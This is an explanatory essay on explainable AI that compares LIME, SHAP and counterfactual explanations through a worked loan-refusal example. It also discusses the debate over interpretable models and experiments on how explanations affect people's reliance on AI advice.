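# Explainable AI as technology, user interface and policy: why no single view is enough

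## What is an AI explanation, and in what sense is it three things?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods and practices meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output, or how the system works in general. Doctors who receive a risk score for a patient may want such an explanation, as may loan officers, judges and the people being scored. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. A sentence in a letter, a coloured map over an X-ray and a printout of a model's internal weights all fit this definition.

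The word "explanation" covers three kinds of work in AI. Engineers compute an explanation. Designers present it to a person through an interface, meaning the wording, graphics, timing and anything the person can click on. Legislators and companies write rules that require it. People who do one kind of work often use the word without considering the other two.

### Why learned models are hard to understand

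Most current AI systems rely on machine learning. To build a model that rates loan applicants, for example, developers feed records of past loans and repayments into a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal values until its outputs fit the records. The model may predict well, but because nobody wrote its rules, its ratings come without reasons. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes trained models that consist of millions of features in a web of dependencies, and calls a model a "black box" if observers either cannot access its internals or can access them but cannot make sense of them. A bank could solve the access problem by disclosing its model's internals, but that would not make them easier to understand.

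Gunning and Aha (2019) recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that older AI systems worked through explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. Such a trace is about as accurate as an explanation can get, but it disappointed readers because a summary of a system's inner workings did not give them the understanding they needed.

Developers of learned models can offer an explanation in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The standard example is a short decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Or they can build whichever model predicts best and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Many of these procedures work without access to the model's internals, by feeding it chosen inputs and measuring how the outputs change. Some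 then construct a simpler model that imitates the original, and people often call this simpler model the explanation. Mittelstadt objects to that usage because the simpler model only approximates the original and is a tool from which someone can derive explanatory statements.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension, in which the most accurate techniques are often the least explainable, though they label their graph of it "notional". Phillips and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees no necessary trade-off and holds that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models unless someone can show that none is accurate enough. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, partly agree with Rudin. They say that interpretable models can perform comparably where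 data is well structured and the features are meaningful, and that organisations sometimes pick opaque models simply because they are available off the shelf or take less work to prepare. Loan files have orderly, named fields, so they seem well suited to interpretable models.

The label "interpretable" is also a claim that developers have to prove, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives some words more weight than others. Many researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that reading.

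Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole model. A refused applicant usually wants a local one, while a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of applicants needs a global one. A local approximation holds only for a small region of cases, so it cannot describe the whole model. Phillips and colleagues note that a global explanation can sometimes supply local ones, as when someone who has a bank's whole decision tree traces one applicant's path through it.

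### One refused loan, from model to effect

In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a delivery business applies to her bank for a loan to replace a van. The bank's model rates her a poor risk based on her file.

A post-hoc method then runs the model on slightly altered versions of her file. The results show that the rating depended mostly on how much of her existing credit limit she uses, and less on how recently she moved. The loan officer sees these results as a bar chart on a screen, next to the recommendation to refuse. A week later, the applicant gets a letter in which the bank describes the factor with the longest bar, using a sentence from its stock of approved wordings.

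The officer has to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it, while the applicant has to work out what happened and whether she can do anything about it. She might pay down a card and apply again, which would be recourse, a realistic way to get a different outcome in future. She might instead dispute the refusal and ask for a review, which is contestation, or she might give up. The letter may also fulfil a legal duty that the bank owes her, and it may become evidence if she complains.

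Each step in this chain can use only what the previous step passed on. If the method never examined how two facts in the applicant's file acted together, no graphic can show it. If the bank's wording leaves out the second reason, she cannot correct an error about her address.

The chain is also longer than most technical work considers. Gunning and Aha's evaluation scheme runs from the system to its explanation, and then to a user who makes a decision. In the loan case that user is the officer, while the applicant, whom the decision affects, never uses the system. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) also find a gap in the law in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. They examined the European Union's AI Act using the case of a system that helps hospitals decide which patients can leave intensive care. They argue that the Act deals mainly with providers, who develop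 a system, and deployers, who put it to use. The clinician who uses the system gets little attention, and the relation between clinician and patient stays implicit.

### Three tests that can come apart

Engineers ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning how accurately it describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. One common check is to erase the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. The bank can do this without asking the loan officer's opinion. If the chart ranks the applicant's credit use highest, but the model still rejects her with the same confidence when the bank blanks out that input, something is wrong with the chart.

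Designers ask whether the reader understands the explanation and acts well on it. For the officer, acting well means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. For the applicant, it means taking a step that could help her. Gunning and Aha insist that only experiments with people can answer these questions. Asking readers whether they understood is not enough. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar, distinguish the understanding people report from the understanding they show when tested.

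As policy, an explanation can be judged by whether it meets the bank's duty to explain and whether it serves the purpose of that duty. A weak rule can be very easy to meet. Phillips and colleagues make delivering an explanation a principle of its own, "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible", with intelligibility and accuracy as separate principles. If a law required only delivery, banks would send letters, but the letters might be neither accurate nor intelligible. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call this danger a "transparency fallacy", meaning an illusion of remedy in place of substantive help.

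The van loan can be varied to pass each test and fail another.

Suppose the chart is faithful and the letter accurately gives the main reason as "revolving utilisation". The applicant thinks this means she has too many credit cards, so she cancels one she never uses. Her total limit falls while her debt stays the same, so she is now using a larger share of her limit, and an accurate explanation has led her to make her position worse.

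Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite failure with a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the loan officer saw these highlights on the applicant's business plan, the officer would trust the recommendations with sensible-looking highlights, overrule the others, and decide better than before, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, but they argue that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results. Good results are therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

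Now suppose a rule requires a written reason for every refusal but sets no standard for the reason. The bank puts the same clear sentence about insufficient income in every letter. It has met the duty as written, and every applicant understands the sentence. Our applicant looks for a co-signer, although her income played no part in the refusal. The rule can also fail when the officer's screen shows a faithful and clear explanation but the applicant, whom the rule was meant to protect, receives a refusal with no explanation.

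Invented cases prove only that the tests can give different results. We need experiments and the record of actual rules to find out how often this happens in practice.

### How the three strands arose

The term XAI goes back about half a century, to the era of logic-based expert systems. The current wave owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, shows a user facing an opaque system with questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". The proposed remedy combined an explainable model with an explanation interface. Machine-learning research would supply the model, research on human-computer interaction would supply the interface, and a separate team would study the psychology of explanation.

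In his slides, Gunning calls for the two boxes to be developed jointly, "as an Integrated System", and expects every developer team to combine a machine-learning group with a human-computer interaction group. Researchers seem to have kept the two separate anyway. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic review, describes the design of XAI systems since DARPA as two different stages, one for the model and one for the user interface. Looking back on the 2016 vision at the 2025 seminar, Stumpf complained that many XAI studies include no human evaluation. At the same seminar, Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties for judging XAI systems, gathered from 160 publications, with much overlap and confusion in the terms.

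Human-centred XAI grew out of dissatisfaction with this situation. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, trace part of it to the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argued that the field had too little grounding in the social and behavioural sciences. On Miller's account, people who ask for an explanation usually want a contrast (why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?), settle for one or two causes out of many, and expect something like a conversation. Liao and Varshney conclude that explainability "lies in the perception and reception of the person receiving the explanation" rather than in the model alone. They add that researchers built many of the available algorithms mainly to help developers inspect their own models, so it is unclear whether they suit anyone else.

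The policy strand began with a dispute over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that there were several reasons to doubt both that such a right legally existed and that it was feasible.

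The dispute over what the law requires also shaped what engineers now compute. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists legal and technical barriers to explaining an algorithm's internal logic and proposes a form of explanation that avoids them. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had been using less of their credit limit. The bank can do this without disclosing its model.

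Work on one strand draws on the others less often than one might expect. Hummel and colleagues observe that researchers often study the AI Act and XAI independently. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, one participant said technical explanations were often missing because nobody had thought of them at the start.

### The thesis and its rival

The argument for treating the three sides together rests on two claims. The first is about evaluation: an explanation that passes one test may still fail the others. The second is about design: choices made on one side limit what people on the other sides can achieve.

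The view that an AI explanation is three things has no single author. Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023) come close in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, which divides transparency into algorithmic, interaction and social levels. They think all three are necessary for trust in AI. Larsson and colleagues use four facets, adding the audience's literacy. They describe the facets as entangled because transparency is limited by what anyone can know about a system, how someone conveys it, how much the audience can absorb and what the law lets companies keep secret.

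In the van loan example, a method that only ranks the reasons for a refusal cannot tell the applicant how far she would have to pay down her debt, however well the designers do their job. A letter allows no follow-up questions, so the bank has to guess what she will want to know. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed account may be accurate but inaccessible to many readers, while a short one may be easy to grasp but leave out much of what the system did. Whoever chooses between them needs to know who will read the explanation and why the rule requires it.

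On the rival view, specialists can work separately and combine their results. Engineers would certify that a method is faithful, designers would make its output readable, and lawyers would check the combined result against the rules. Much of engineering works this way, and the claim about evaluation also supports this view, because different people can run the tests if the tests are distinct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the best reason for keeping at least one test separate. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human opinion measures plausibility, so using it in a test of faithfulness corrupts the test. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful account of the reasons, and believes it.

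That argument supports separate measurement, but it does not show that separate design will work, and the rival view depends on both. The rival view also depends on engineers having a settled way to certify that an explanation is faithful, which they do not yet have. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers measure it through different proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. The two views differ on whether design can be done separately. If engineers can choose a method without knowing who will read its output or what the law requires of it, the specialists can safely work separately.

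## What do explanation methods compute, and what do they leave open?

What explanation methods compute determines whether engineers can choose one without knowing who will read the explanations. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations dominate the debate over decisions about people. LIME and Shapley values are feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for an output.

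A small model makes explanation methods easier to compare. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 2I − U + 3H, where I is yearly income in units of $10,000, U is the share of the credit limit in use in units of 10 percentage points, and H is years of credit history. The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, uses 70% of his limit and has one year of history. He scores 8 − 7 + 3 = 4, so the lender refuses him.

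### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works on any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The software goes through five steps:

1. It rewrites the case in terms a person can follow, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text.
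2. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are close to the original case.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few inputs to these weighted results and reports that model's weights.

LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the case being explained, π gives less weight to cases farther from it, and Ω penalises complexity. Users have to choose how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If it falls off slowly, the explanation averages over cases that have little in common with the one being explained.

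LIME can expose serious flaws in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers also acknowledge limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important image patches cannot convey that reason. And if a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

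The lender's formula is already linear, so a version of LIME that works on the raw figures returns the formula's weights of 2, −1 and 3. Each weight is how much one more unit of that input would change the result, and it is the same for every applicant. The ranking of the weights depends on the units. If the lender counted history in months instead of years, its weight would fall from 3 to 0.25, and income would have the largest weight.

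### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to AI models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, which is the case or group the method compares him with.

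The software starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each switch. The size of a move can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the software averages over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the expected output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs come from the baseline. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

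Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions: the baseline output and the shares must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions determine how to divide the difference between the two outputs, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

For a linear model with inputs treated as independent, the share is simply the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. Against an average applicant with an income of $50,000, the income share is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. The full results for two baselines are:

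| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Credit use | History | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant ($50,000, 40%, 3 years) | 15 | −2 | −3 | −6 | Short history |
| Narrowly approved applicants ($70,000, 50%, 1 year) | 12 | −6 | −2 | 0 | Low income |

Both rows lead to the applicant's score of 4, since 15 − 11 = 4 and 12 − 8 = 4.

### Counterfactuals: a search for a different outcome

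Counterfactual software searches for an altered input x′ that is close to the person's real data x and produces the desired output y′. In the version that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposes, the software keeps the model fixed and minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to the target, and the second is small when the input has changed little. The software raises λ until the output is close enough. It can find several counterfactuals for the same person by starting from different random points.

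The result depends heavily on d, the measure of distance. The same paper tests this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, and race restricted to valid values, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. Rescaling each input by how much it varies gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead. The researchers recommend dividing the size of each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data, and adding up the results. This favours counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

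Our loan applicant is 6 points short. He would get the loan if he raised his income to $70,000, cut his credit use to 10%, or reached three years of history. The nearest of these depends on the lender's other customers, because the software divides each change by the typical variation among them. If incomes typically vary by $20,000, credit use by 20 percentage points and histories by four years, the distances are 1.5, 3 and 0.5, so the software recommends a longer history. At a lender whose customers' histories vary by only one year, the distance for history is 2, so it recommends a higher income.

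Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. The scaling reflects the spread of the lender's data, but the applicant cares about how much money, effort and time a change would take.

### Several correct reasons for one refusal

The lender can truthfully tell this applicant that his history is too short, that his income is too low, or that he would get the loan if he paid down his cards. These statements answer different questions, so more data or better software would not make them converge. Comparing him with average applicants shows where he falls furthest behind them. Comparing him with narrowly approved applicants shows what separates him from that group. They also have one year of history, so this comparison gives history a share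 of zero, even though two more years of it would get him approved.

US credit rules do not require a single method for selecting a lender's reasons. Under official commentary published by the Federal Reserve, a lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Both methods are acceptable for our applicant, but they yield different main reasons.

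Barocas and colleagues see no natural way to choose between such "principal reasons" and counterfactuals, because they serve different aims. A principal reason justifies the decision by showing the applicant what counted most against him, while a counterfactual helps him get a different result next time. These aims can conflict, because a characteristic that nobody can change may be the most important one to disclose in a justification but the least useful in advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could therefore hide that a decision depended largely on race. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race shows that race affected the outcome, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

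Even a reader who wants advice may need more than one counterfactual, because a single suggestion doesn't show whether it is the only way. For our applicant, a $70,000 income would be sufficient but not necessary, since he has two other routes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason.

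The best route also depends on facts the model does not contain. Waiting two years does not help someone who needs a van now, and paying down a credit card is easy only for someone with savings. Barocas and colleagues add that real actions often change several inputs at once. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment, which a credit model may also use.

### Why methods disagree on complex models

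Anyone can work out by hand why the methods give different answers for the lender's formula, but with a complex model even specialists may struggle to do so. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

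The researchers then applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

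Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence of error than it first appears. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. A conflict points to a fault in a method only if both methods use the same baseline, the same definition of v(S) and the same way of altering inputs. In the loan table, for example, the two rows give different main reasons, but neither contains a mistake. Even where this accounts for the disagreement, practitioners still have to decide which quantity they want.

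*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they treat inputs that interact and inputs that are correlated. Suppose people with short credit histories also tend to have low incomes. One version of SHAP varies each input independently, so it attributes to a short history only its own effect on the score. Another version accounts for the correlation, so it also attributes to a short history some of the effect of low income, because a short history is a sign of low income. *GRANITE* divides the cases into regions where interactions or correlations have little influence, so that the methods agree more within each region.

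Explanations can still vary when the method stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of sorting a continuous input into bins, such as replacing exact incomes with income bands. In up to 94% of cases, SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so binning should affect a letter that names only the top reason less than a bar chart of the values.

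LIME's explanations also vary because it generates its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty. In the binning study, rerunning LIME changed the rankings more than binning did.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that their attributions differed. A lender could therefore replace its model, make the same decisions and give applicants different reasons for them.

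### What readers wrongly infer

Interactions also make individual SHAP values easy to misread. A lender might add 6 points only if an applicant has both a high income and a long history. If our applicant has neither and the baseline applicant has both, SHAP splits the 6 lost points equally, giving −3 to income and −3 to history. The applicant might conclude that a higher income alone would add 3 points, but it would add none, because he would still lack the long history.

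Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how this problem can affect a common graph, the SHAP dependence plot, which shows many people's SHAP values for one input, such as age, against the value of that input. In one heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age rose with age among a patient and the 50 most similar patients. The predicted risk fell when the researchers changed only this patient's age, although a doctor would naturally infer from the plot that the model would rate him a higher risk if he were older. The plot shows only age's share of the prediction, but changing age can also alter the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise.

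Additive models are the exception because they add up separate contributions from each input. Each SHAP value therefore depends only on its own input, and the plot accurately shows how the prediction changes. The formula 2I − U + 3H is additive, but complex models usually are not.

People can also draw false inferences from counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save for two years. In doing so, she assumes monotonicity, meaning that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and stability of the counterfactual, meaning that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and her salary has changed. She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that similar applicants would succeed by making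 similar changes.

A counterfactual guarantees the outcome only at one exact point, so it can be correct even if all three assumptions are false. Günther and colleagues plot an example from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which working more hours than suggested reverses the favourable outcome. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could end up worse off.

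Our lender's formula is monotone, but its nearest counterfactuals leave no margin. An income of $70,000 gives the applicant exactly 10 points, so a rise of one percentage point in his credit use would lead to another refusal. An income of $75,000 would give him 11 points, enough to keep him approved after a rise of ten percentage points. Someone has to decide how much margin to include, which depends on how his circumstances are likely to change before he reapplies and on whether the lender retrains its model, as lenders routinely do. Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "explanation card" stating how far each explanation holds.

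### When an explanation carries information

A cautious reader who drops all these assumptions and keeps only what the explanation strictly implies may learn nothing useful about a complex model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models that a reader considers possible. Let P be the models among them that give this person the same output as the real one, and let E be the models in P that also yield the same explanation. The explanation is informative if R(E) < R(P), where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. Ruling out a few odd models is therefore not enough unless the remaining set is also less able to fit random labels.

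This requirement goes beyond faithfulness, because an explanation such as "You scored 4 because the model gave you a 4" is faithful but adds nothing to the score.

How much SHAP values reveal about a model depends heavily on what the reader already knows. Suppose our applicant knows that the lender's model is linear and what the average applicant's figures are. He can then recover all the weights by dividing each SHAP value by the gap between his own figure and the average: −2 ÷ −1 = 2, −3 ÷ 3 = −1 and −6 ÷ −2 = 3. If he knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, he can learn nothing useful from the same three values about how it treats anyone else, because a deep enough tree can produce those values for him and still fit almost any pattern of decisions for other people.

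Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if the depth has a known limit. It is also uninformative for additive models built from arbitrarily deep trees, so additivity alone is not enough. Explanations based on gradients, the slopes that LIME approximates, are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but become informative if there are known limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes.

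If the software guarantees that a counterfactual is the nearest one possible, anyone who is closer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as he did. That is informative even for very complex models. Practical tools search for some nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so their results are informative only if the reader knows that the model is fairly simple.

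Developers can fix this by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity or by certifying that the explanation changes little within a stated region. Without such assurances, Günther and colleagues consider these explanations unsuitable for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses.

Their theorems concern what a reader can infer, and they do not show that lenders' models behave erratically. Trained models may be much smoother than the worst cases in the proofs. The results also separate informative explanations from uninformative ones without measuring how much information an explanation carries, so a bank cannot use them to determine how simple its model has to be. Explanations can still be useful as leads. In the newsgroup example, Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME's result against the training data, where 99% of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism class.

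One objection is that a local explanation should only give the rationale for one decision, without revealing how the model behaves elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods compute their explanations by probing the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the rationale cannot be separated from that behaviour. Their reply is strongest for applicants who want to reapply, because they need to know how the model will treat figures they do not have yet, and less convincing for someone who only wants to know what counted against him this time.

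The results also give a mathematical reason why designers depend on engineers: no interface can add information that the method never produced.

### The case for interpretable models

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such models need not be less accurate, and gives two main examples. The first is her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. The second is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age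 and number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, readers cannot tell which 10% is wrong. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

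Her remaining arguments are practical. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see inside the model may not realise this.

Critics mainly dispute how far Rudin's argument extends. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but like Gunning and Aha, they see a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as loan files. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She accepts that some high-stakes uses might require a black box, though she had not come across one. She also says that a company that sells predictions may find it hard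 to profit from a model made up of three published rules.

A second criticism is that a simple form does not guarantee a readable model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model with thousands of significant inputs. Mittelstadt says people can grasp a whole model only if it is relatively simple, with few inputs, interactions or rules. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

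Our lender's formula avoids even these criticisms, because it has three inputs and visible weights and nobody needs to approximate it. Yet the main reason for refusal was short history when we compared the applicant with one baseline and low income when we compared him with another, and we still found three different routes to approval. Using an interpretable model settles whether the explanation is faithful, but the lender still has to choose a comparison. That choice depends on whether the applicant wants to understand what counted against him or find out what he can do next.

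The lender could avoid the choice by sending him the formula, or every answer that follows from it. This might work well with three inputs, and engineers would not need to know anything about the reader. Learned models often have far more inputs. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who finds the complete model overwhelming and would rather have one suggestion that suits his life. To make that suggestion, the lender would need to know about his savings, health and family plans, which he may not want to share.

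## Do explanations help people who take advice from AI?

Even an accurate, well-chosen explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. To test this, researchers put people in the loan officer's position, where they look at a case, receive a recommendation from an AI system and make the final decision. The most informative experiments compare people who see the recommendation with an explanation and people who see the same recommendation without one. A comparison with people who have no AI doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because it also includes the benefit of the advice.

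### Outcomes that can move apart

Accuracy is the share of decisions that people get right. Trust and satisfaction are attitudes, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people whether they understand or by testing them. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, underreliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

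Suppose two equally skilled loan officers decide the same 100 applications. Without help, each would get 64 right. An AI system recommends approval or refusal and is correct on 80 of the applications. For each application, both officers make a first decision, see the recommendation and then make a final decision, but only one also sees explanations.

| Measure | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
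|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 60 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (overreliance) | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 76% |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 72 |
| Switched to the right answer after a wrong first decision | 10 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Kept a right first decision against wrong advice | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The explanations made the second officer more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. She made four more correct decisions than her colleague when the AI was right and four fewer when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was the same. The explanations might look successful to a researcher who measured only agreement, and would look harmful to one who measured only overreliance.

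The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. In the example, explanations make the officer more likely to follow the AI's advice, by 5 percentage points when it is right and by 20 when it is wrong. If the AI were right about 95 applications, the officer would make almost four more correct decisions with explanations than without them. If it were right about only 50, the officer would make seven or eight fewer. Researchers often set the AI's accuracy themselves, by selecting cases or tampering with the model, so an experiment's result can partly reflect that choice.

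Agreement is also a weak measure because people may have reached the same conclusion as the AI before seeing its advice. The officer with explanations agreed with 12 wrong recommendations, but in 6 of those cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. The last two rows of the table leave such cases out. Researchers call the rates in these rows relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and can calculate them only if participants make an initial decision before seeing the advice.

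Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found little consensus on how to measure it. Ten used the older approach, which counts every wrong decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance, and another ten used the relative rates. Two experiments can therefore report different levels of overreliance for the same behaviour.

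What people say about an AI is a poor guide to how they use its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an experiment in which participants checked claims with an AI's help. They rated written explanations as more helpful than none, but the explanations did not change how they relied on the AI. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures. Those who had a larger bonus to lose and read that the disease was life-threatening followed more wrong advice than the others, but reported about the same trust in the AI.

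### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people classified cases that had a known correct answer, and Haag measured the share of correct decisions. The analysis covers only experiments that gave each participant one kind of support, because people who try several may carry over what they have learned.

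Haag reports effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Their advantage over people given AI advice alone was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects would be about 5 points and less than 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

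An average close to zero could combine large benefits in some settings with large harm in others. Haag measured this variation with I², the percentage of the differences between results that is not due to sampling chance. I² was 86% when explained AI was compared with no support and 50% when it was compared with AI alone. Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. However, when Haag removed 5 unusual results out of 68 from the comparison with AI alone, I² fell to 15% and the average barely changed, to 0.10. So apart from a few exceptions, the experiments seem to show a fairly consistent, small benefit.

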